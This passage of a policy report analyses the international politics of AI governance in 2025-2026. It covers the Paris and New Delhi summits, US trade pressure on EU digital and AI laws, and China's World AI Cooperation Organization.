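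Vance also said that America did not want to go it alone, but that creating trust required other governments to adopt rules friendlier to AI development. If he is right, the strain on alliances comes from the partners who regulate heavily. Critics of the administration think instead that rules create trust and that trust brings partners.

Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her speech. CSIS saw this as a sign of how far apart the two sides were, but also noted that she, too, talked about action and optimism. She announced €50 billion of investment in AI to add to a private pledge of €150 billion.

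The American delegation matched Vance's message. Three sources told Reuters that it included no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute (*Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office went instead, according to BusinessWorld (*Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*).

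### How isolated Washington was

The United States was in a small minority among its allies, but RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reported that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley Park but are not on the Paris list, although their absence does not prove that they refused.

Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, but its reasons gave the United States little support. The British government said that the text did too little on governance and security, while the Americans reportedly thought that it leaned too far towards multilateralism. Critics said that Britain, too, had lost credibility. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact made this criticism on the day of the refusal, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

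All EU member states had voted to endorse the statement by 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), so these allies' signatures were not a response to his speech. Any damage to the alliances would have to appear in what they did afterwards. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, but their reason was the lack of tangible results. A year after the Paris summit, 51 of the 58 states that had signed there signed another declaration, this time alongside the United States.

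### What New Delhi's declaration contains

That declaration came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It covers seven themes, including access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. Under most themes, the signatories "take note of" an initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared collection of tools for testing whether systems are trustworthy. The security section mentions industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

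The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy, lists 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The states include the United States and Britain, along with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States on the list | 58 | 87 |
| United States and United Kingdom | did not sign | signed |
| China | signed | signed |
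| UN work on AI | supported | not mentioned |
| Human rights, gender equality, diversity | mentioned | not mentioned |
| Uses of the word "safety" | 4 | 0 |
| Uses of the word "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

The United States also signed a separate declaration with India, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026).

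### Kratsios's offer of strategic autonomy

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but he spent much of his speech on what partners could have instead (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that no country can build every part of an AI system itself, and that one that waits until it can will fall behind. He said countries should buy the best components now while their own companies develop theirs. He called this combination of rapid adoption and "strategic autonomy" achievable, and a necessity for independent nations.

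He announced several programmes to support the offer:

- A National Champions Initiative would fit partner countries' own companies into the American stack.
- An AI Agent Standards Initiative would develop industry-led standards for AI systems that act on a user's behalf.
- Five bodies, including the US Export-Import Bank and a new World Bank fund, would help developing countries pay for American AI.
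- A Tech Prosperity Corps, run through the Peace Corps, would send technical volunteers to help put it to use.

This was a change of tone from the Action Plan, whose critics had complained that it treated partners as customers. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* observed that Kratsios had built his pitch around sovereignty instead of selling everyone the full stack as a single package.

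A buyer's autonomy would depend on what it buys. Kratsios said of American-built infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." The newsletter writer consensusdrift, in *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, called this ownership with conditions, since Washington would keep its influence over upgrades, replacement parts and access to frontier models. A country that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre would have considerable independence, at least until it needed new chips, but one that relies on a closed American model would not, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered four months later.

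Kratsios also told delegates that Trump had repealed the Diffusion Rule, although most of it stayed on the books for another nine months.

He also conceded part of the critics' case. He named a lack of public trust as one of two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and said that regulatory and other frameworks were necessary to earn that trust. He was speaking of American users, but foreign users presumably want reassurance too.

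### Whether the hosts weakened the text for Washington

The New Delhi text omits nearly everything the Americans reportedly disliked in the Paris one. India may have left those things out to get an American signature. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

The drafting history is less clear. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials sent to member states on 10 February, already has almost exactly the final wording. That rules out an American demand at the summit itself, but the draft is marked as revised and does not show who asked for the revisions. India had its own reasons to want a text that almost anyone could sign, and its government delayed publication by a day to collect more names. Russia, China and Iran may also have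 preferred a declaration that mentions national sovereignty and leaves out human rights.

Some of the weakening came before the American refusal. At Seoul, governments had agreed to develop proposals before the Paris summit for thresholds beyond which the risk from a frontier model would be severe. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. French officials had a draft ten days after Trump took office, and Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credited Vance with changing the global conversation, but the hosts had already changed the conversation on safety before he arrived.

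New Delhi was a success by the administration's own standard. The administration opposed global governance, and it joined most US allies in signing a declaration that contains none. Kak objected that the text does not protect the public, which could be true even if the United States lost no allies. Any harm to the United States would come later. The summits were among the few places where the United States and China signed the same text on AI, and a future US government that wants limits on Chinese AI will find little in the 2026 declaration to build on.

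### The network of AI safety institutes

Technical cooperation continued throughout, but with less American leadership. In November 2024 the US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST, the standards agency that housed the American institute, the members announced the results of a first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. They promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" in their mission statement, which appears in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

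In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator and the United States remained a member, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

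The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators of AI systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) acknowledged that the guide builds most notably on a NIST document. So American technical work still shaped what allies did 17 months after the refusal in Paris.

That influence may not last. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. The centre could still share results privately with partner institutes. If it does not, allies will lose information they used to get, a more tangible loss than a missing signature.

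### Two readings of a refused signature

The US refusal to sign in Paris can be read as evidence that the United States is unreliable. Three months after hosting the safety institutes, it did not send its own institute's experts to the summit and rejected a text that was weaker on safety than the ones it had already signed. Partners could reasonably conclude that American positions on AI last only as long as an administration. The refusal broke no promise, so any damage to credibility came from the change of course.

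The other reading is that refusing was more honest than signing a declaration that would have no effect. Bradley said that the Paris draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign it because it was so vague. A government that signs only what it intends to carry out might lose some soft power when it refuses, but its signature would be more credible.

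New Delhi counts against this second reading. If the Americans had objected to empty words, they would have had even more reason to refuse the 2026 text. Their reported objections to diversity, the environment and the UN explain both decisions better. They refused the Paris text because they disagreed with it and signed the New Delhi text, which left those subjects out. This conduct is also honest and fairly predictable. Britain's conduct is harder to explain. It turned down the Paris statement on the grounds that it covered too little on global governance and national security, then signed the New Delhi statement, which covers neither. This makes it more likely that the American position influenced Britain's decision in 2025, despite Downing Street's denial.

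## American pressure on European digital and AI rules

At the summits, the United States only decided which texts it would sign, but it has used tariffs, threats of trade investigations and visa bans to press its allies in the European Union to regulate American technology companies less. Of the EU's 27 members, 23 are also NATO allies. Any harm to the relationship could come from the push for lighter regulation or from the mostly unilateral way the United States pursued it.

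### What the three laws require

The dispute is about three EU laws, along with national taxes on digital services such as France's.

The AI Act, which took effect in stages from February 2025, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

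The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal material, explain their decisions to remove posts and let users appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to children or elections. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. For instance, a gatekeeper may not favour its own services in its search results and must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

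### Why American officials call them barriers

The trade complaint is that these laws mostly affect American companies. When the Commission named the first six gatekeepers in 2023, five were American and the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, presents the DMA as discrimination that justifies tariffs. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative (USTR), has said that the EU's fines on Google alone exceed 2 per cent of the EU budget and are larger than many member states' contributions, as Feng (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

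This complaint has some merit, since European lawmakers knew which companies their size thresholds would cover. But the thresholds apply to companies of any nationality, and Europe has hardly any platforms that large.

The complaint about speech concerns the DSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected to foreign officials demanding that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies", according to TIME's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media 'Censorship'*. If a company finds it cheaper to moderate content the same way everywhere, a European rule could affect what Americans read. The United States also planned a website, freedom.gov, to help Europeans get around the European rules. In response, Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026) argued that the rules make platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and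 are not about censorship.

American officials have attacked the AI Act less often than the other two laws. Their main criticism is that it burdens innovation, which was Vance's theme in Paris.

### Tariffs, threats and visa bans

Ten days after that speech, on 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules. In April the Commission imposed its first fines under the DMA, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. On 28 May, Rubio (2025), in *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, accused some foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and citizens.

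The two sides then made a trade deal. Their *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025), of 21 August, capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent, except where the normal rate was already higher. Both sides also "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers", which the statement does not define. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made companies such as Netflix pay for the traffic they send over European networks. Both sides promised not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions.

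The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. The omission was probably deliberate, because the EU made promises about other laws by name, including its rules on deforestation, carbon border charges and corporate sustainability reports. Either the Europeans refused to bargain over their digital laws, or the negotiators postponed the subject with wording that each side could interpret as it liked. The German Marshall Fund (2025) noted that the framework is not legally binding.

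The ambiguity ended four days later, on 25 August, when Trump threatened extra tariffs on any country that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and said he would also restrict its access to American chips. The threat combined all three elements of the wider argument, since Trump proposed to withhold exports, without consultation, to get other countries to deregulate. It also fit poorly with the statement he had just agreed to, in which the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

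The pressure increased in late 2025. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September under general competition law, and fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December under the DSA. That month the USTR's office said the United States could impose fees on European service companies or restrict them. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* listed some of the companies the office named, including the software maker SAP and Mistral AI, France's leading developer of AI models.

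On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country under a section of immigration law that covers people whose entry could have "serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. DW reported that an American official called him the "mastermind" of the DSA. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt". The other four ran campaign groups. Two led HateAid, a German organisation that reports illegal content to platforms, and two were British, although Britain is outside the EU and has its own online safety law. None of the five was a serving official, so the bans did not directly restrict anyone who enforces the DSA. They may still have discouraged researchers and campaigners who need to travel to the United States.

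In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs. The administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. ITIF quoted Greer as saying in April that Washington and the Commission were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". But in June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

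The sharpest exchange came in July:

- On 21 July, Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, reported that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to take action, including trade investigations.
- On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, as Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026) reported.
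- On 24 July, Trump said he would open a Section 301 investigation, that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that the EU would face a substantial tariff, according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*.

A presidential post does not open an investigation. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) noted that the USTR would generally need to publish a notice, define the scope and take comments before imposing tariffs.

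In October, Washington again told Brussels that it would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU enforced the DMA more gently, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quoted. In November, the USTR (2026) reached a Section 301 finding against the EU and 13 other economies over excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules. It proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods and will take comments until 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). That rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 deal, so the finding may be mostly a way to restore the tariffs that the court removed. By 1 December, American duties on steel and aluminium had reached 50 per cent (Euronews, *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?*, 2026).

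### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The EU loosened its AI rules during this period. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and EU governments gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) described Parliament's vote as simplifying the law while keeping its main provisions.

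The table shows the original and current dates of application. The current dates come from a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
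| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans added by the omnibus | none | 2 December 2026 |
| National schemes for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

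The omnibus mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. It also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations and bans AI for making non-consensual intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The deepfake ban covers the kind of images Grok produced, so in this respect the EU made its rules for American companies stricter.

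Some critics think the EU gave up very little. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that the EU had only gained time.

The DSA and the DMA stayed in force, and the Commission kept using them. The five fines mentioned above total about €4.7 billion, but they are well below the legal maximum. The July fine on Google was less than 0.3 per cent of its parent company Alphabet's 2024 revenue of roughly $350 billion. American pressure may have kept the fines down, but regulators often fine companies far less than the law allows.

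### The attempt to depend less on America

In June 2026, the month Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, the Commission proposed its European Technological Sovereignty Package. The package includes plans to build advanced chips and AI infrastructure in Europe and to use more open-source software. Scott (2026) observed in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that the proposals do not name the United States. Von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

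Scott doubts that Europe can carry this out. Its governments are short of money, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure. France wants to replace American suppliers, but Poland and other eastern members are reluctant to loosen ties with the United States, which protects them from Russia. Open-source software does not guarantee independence either, since developers in the United States contributed more of it in 2025 than those in any other country. Participants in a workshop that Scott ran said that one European government tried an open-source model from a non-European company and found unexpected biases.

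The package is weak evidence that the fight over digital rules cost the United States an ally. Von der Leyen had called for digital sovereignty since 2024, and Scott traces the hardening of European attitudes to Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland in early 2026, not to any dispute about technology. The digital threats, especially the threat to withhold chips, may have added to the distrust. But by then Greenland had given European officials who already wanted to buy fewer American services a more alarming reason to do so.

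### Did the pressure work?

Supporters of the pressure can point to results. The EU renounced network fees, agreed to talk about the DMA, delayed its most burdensome AI rules and said it would buy American chips. NATO survived, and the US and the EU were still negotiating at the end of 2026. On this account, Washington got lighter regulation for its companies and lost nothing essential.

European rules changed least in the areas where American officials applied the most pressure. The officials aimed most of their threats at the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes, but the Commission was still issuing large fines under the DMA 17 months after Trump's first memorandum, and France had kept its tax. The EU made its largest changes to the AI Act, which the trade statement does not mention, but it left in place the chapter on general-purpose models, which matters most to companies such as OpenAI and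 Google. The delay helps American firms that sell hiring software, but it also helps European makers of machinery and medical devices.

Critics of the pressure can describe the same events as a temporary retreat. In their account, the EU made some concessions on its rules because it still needed American chips, cloud services and protection, and is using the time to build alternatives. This fits the June package and von der Leyen's language. It also fits the pattern of hedging, since a government that expects more threats would want to avoid a confrontation until it has other suppliers. So far, though, Europe's steps towards independence are mostly proposals, and it still depends on the United States. If the EU buys anything like $40 billion worth of American chips, its computing centres will rely on American technology for years.

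Both accounts assume that American pressure caused the EU to change course on AI. The main evidence against that assumption is *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on the technology sector and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The report was published in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, so it cannot have been a response to him.

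European companies made the same argument in their own interest. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In September Draghi called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

One reason the omnibus gives for the delay is that technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to be able to show that they complied with the high-risk rules by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply with the rules before most of the standards existed.

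Concerns about competitiveness and missing standards explain the EU's choice of which rules to postpone better than American pressure does, but they don't rule out American influence. Tariff threats may have helped Europeans who already wanted lighter rules, or made the Commission act sooner. They may also have made concessions harder by making any change look like surrender. The public record is not enough to determine which of these effects the threats had, though internal records of the negotiations could be.

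### Is the choice between regulation and innovation false?

The argument that Europe must loosen its rules to compete has a prominent critic in Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that regulation is not the main reason why Europe has no equivalent of Google or Amazon. She gives four other causes:

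- Europe's digital market is still divided by language and national law, so companies find it hard to grow across borders.
- Its capital markets are shallow, so start-ups struggle to raise large sums.
- Its bankruptcy laws are harsh and its business culture punishes failure, which discourages risky ventures.
- It attracts fewer talented immigrants than the United States does.

Timing supports her argument. The American giants were already dominant when the EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act came later, so these laws cannot have caused Europe to fall behind. In the earlier model of two countries deciding whether to drop their rules, Bradford thinks that *g*, the lead a country gains by deregulating, is small.

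The most convincing reply accepts nearly all of this. Draghi, too, blames fragmented markets and a lack of capital, but he counts regulation as a further cause. A law can do harm now even if it did not create the original gap, and there is evidence that the GDPR did harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave the market and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the economists estimated that consumers lost out overall, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

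This evidence counts against the claim that there is no trade-off, but not against Bradford's main point that other causes matter more. It also concerns small app developers and a privacy law, whereas the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to a few very large companies, which can afford to comply. The Act's high-risk rules are a closer parallel because they also cover smaller firms, and the EU has postponed them.

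Bradford and Draghi both recommend a more complete single market and deeper capital markets. If these reforms worked, they would do more to produce European rivals to American technology companies than delaying the AI Act would. Those rivals would make it easier for European governments to buy less from the United States.

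## The United Nations and China's rival AI organisation

American officials could attack Europe's existing digital laws, but the United Nations has hardly any binding rules on AI, so critics of the administration worry about who will write them. They warn that a country that withdraws from the negotiations lets a rival take control of them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, make a commercial version of this argument. They expect that if other governments adopt Chinese rules and technical standards, Chinese companies will sell models abroad more easily, while American companies will face extra costs and political dilemmas. They want Washington to help shape multilateral rules even though it distrusts the bodies that make them.

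The warning is right only if the United States has really left, the bodies it left have some power, and China has gained influence it would not have had anyway.

### How the American position changed

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. About 120 countries co-sponsored it and all 193 members accepted it. China led a second resolution that year on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure, which also passed by consensus.

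In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states endorsed the plan unanimously, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, so the United States did not block it at that stage.

A month later, on 24 September, Kratsios spoke at a Security Council debate on AI. He said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control and global governance of AI, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and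 "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress. Instead of global governance, he offered to help allies and trade partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology.

That offer partly answers Wong and Fedasiuk, because the administration expects standards to follow exports. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* linked the speech to Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI exports, which is meant to spread American governance models along with the technology.

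The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the UN, respectfully but firmly, that it would not dictate American policy. The two new bodies had no power to do so, although Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and Panama's foreign minister said the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework for AI. Nine months later Panama joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing supplies of AI technology and minerals, despite disagreeing with Washington about regulation.

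China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios. He supported a central role for the UN and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. Like the Americans, Russia's representative questioned what the UN should do, doubting that a subject as general as AI fell within the Security Council's mandate.

The clearest break with allies came in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Less than two years earlier, the United States had led a resolution that every member accepted.

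### The scientific panel and the Geneva meeting

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regional groups. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its task is to assess the evidence about AI every year, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

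The panel presented the report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The session was the first international forum on AI to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Delegates discussed the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Guterres called for a global governance system and proposed a pledge on child safety. He also wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind governments.

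The United States took part, but at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, was also an official rather than a politician, but he was more senior than Strickland. He called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

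American companies played a bigger part in the UN's AI meetings that week than the American government did. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency had helped launch a few days earlier, first met in Geneva on 8 July. Its roughly 44 members include several heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The companies can defend their commercial interests there, but they cannot make commitments or negotiate with China for the US government.

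Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that gave priority to capacity-building, which means training people and building infrastructure, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments seem to want computers, skills and money more than rules, whereas the critics' argument assumes that they want rules and resent Washington for refusing them. This preference probably reflects the number of developing countries in the UN, and America's mostly rich allies may have answered differently, but the developing countries are the ones that China is trying to recruit.

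### What China's organisation offers

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, two months before Kratsios addressed the Security Council. China had already announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when the Biden administration was helping to build the international AI summits. China would therefore probably have sought a larger role whatever Trump did, but American withdrawal may have made other governments more willing to join WAICO.

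Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Members commit the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, a "people-centered approach", and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective. A government could support all of these general aims without changing how it regulates AI.

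Chinese officials first said the organisation would write rules. Ma said in 2025 that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was emphasising practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, which is closer to what governments asked for in Geneva.

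The most concrete part of the offer so far is training. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places were split evenly among the 37 other countries that have now signed, each would get about 27 a year. That would help a small country with few AI specialists, but it is unlikely to change the foreign policy of a country as large as Indonesia or Brazil.

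China also offers a political principle, "digital sovereignty". In a position paper presented to a UN meeting on digital security in July 2026, China asserted that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in developing the technology (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). This sounds much like the "strategic autonomy" that Kratsios offered in New Delhi. Each power promises other countries independence but hopes they will depend on its technology rather than its rival's.

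WAICO is still being set up. After the signing ceremony, its members were still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. No country ratified the agreement until November, when China did, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo was then still talking about getting the organisation running.

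### Who has joined

Eight countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and one more had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. Guo gave the same number on 9 November, so WAICO had gained nine members in its first month or so and none in the next three months.

The table classifies 24 of the 38 by their relationship with the United States.

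| Relationship with the United States | WAICO members |
|---|---|
| Defence treaty | Brazil |
| Disputed treaty status | Venezuela |
| "Major non-NATO ally", without a defence treaty | Pakistan |
| No defence treaty | Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, Dominica, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |
| Rivals, or countries long under American sanctions | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Sudan |

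Brazil belongs to the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which the United States and many Latin American countries promised to defend one another. Venezuela left that treaty in 2015, but opposition legislators voted to return in 2019. Pakistan's status as a major non-NATO ally makes it easier for the country to buy American weapons but does not commit the United States to defend it.

The other 14 members are mostly African and Asian. *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the first signatories. The United States has no mutual defence treaty with any African country. Neither of its two allies in Southeast Asia, the Philippines and Thailand, is among the five first signatories from that region listed in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). India did not sign either. It seems very unlikely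 that Japan, South Korea or a NATO member could have joined without attracting wide attention.

Brazil's signature is therefore the closest example of the United States losing an ally, but it is a weak one. Brazil helped to found the BRICS group with Russia, India and China in 2009, long before the dispute over AI rules, and in 2025 Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods. Either would explain why Brazil might want to keep other options open.

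The partners without treaties may matter more. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam are large or growing markets for AI, and both powers want their business. Their signatures look like hedging, as does Kazakhstan's, which came three weeks after it joined Pax Silica. But Washington need not lose from hedging, because a country can take Chinese training places and keep buying American chips. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 can't explain why Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia joined WAICO, because all three had signed four months earlier.

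### How isolated Washington was in September 2026

The speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 made the American position look more isolated than WAICO's membership does. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds with Guterres and Lula, and Gold judged the White House to be isolated.

That judgement is hard to dispute on the question of rules. It fits the vote on the scientific panel, when allies had to take a public position and voted against Washington. But those allies risked very little by making speeches and voting on 40 experts. Lula had favoured regulating technology companies for years, so his speech is poor evidence that Brazil was moving away from the United States.

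On 2 September, three weeks before Trump spoke, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agreed on a statement while the United States held the group's presidency. They included representatives of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India. The statement covers pro-innovation policy, worker training, intellectual property, standards and investment in AI supply chains. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the beginnings of Trump's answer to WAICO.

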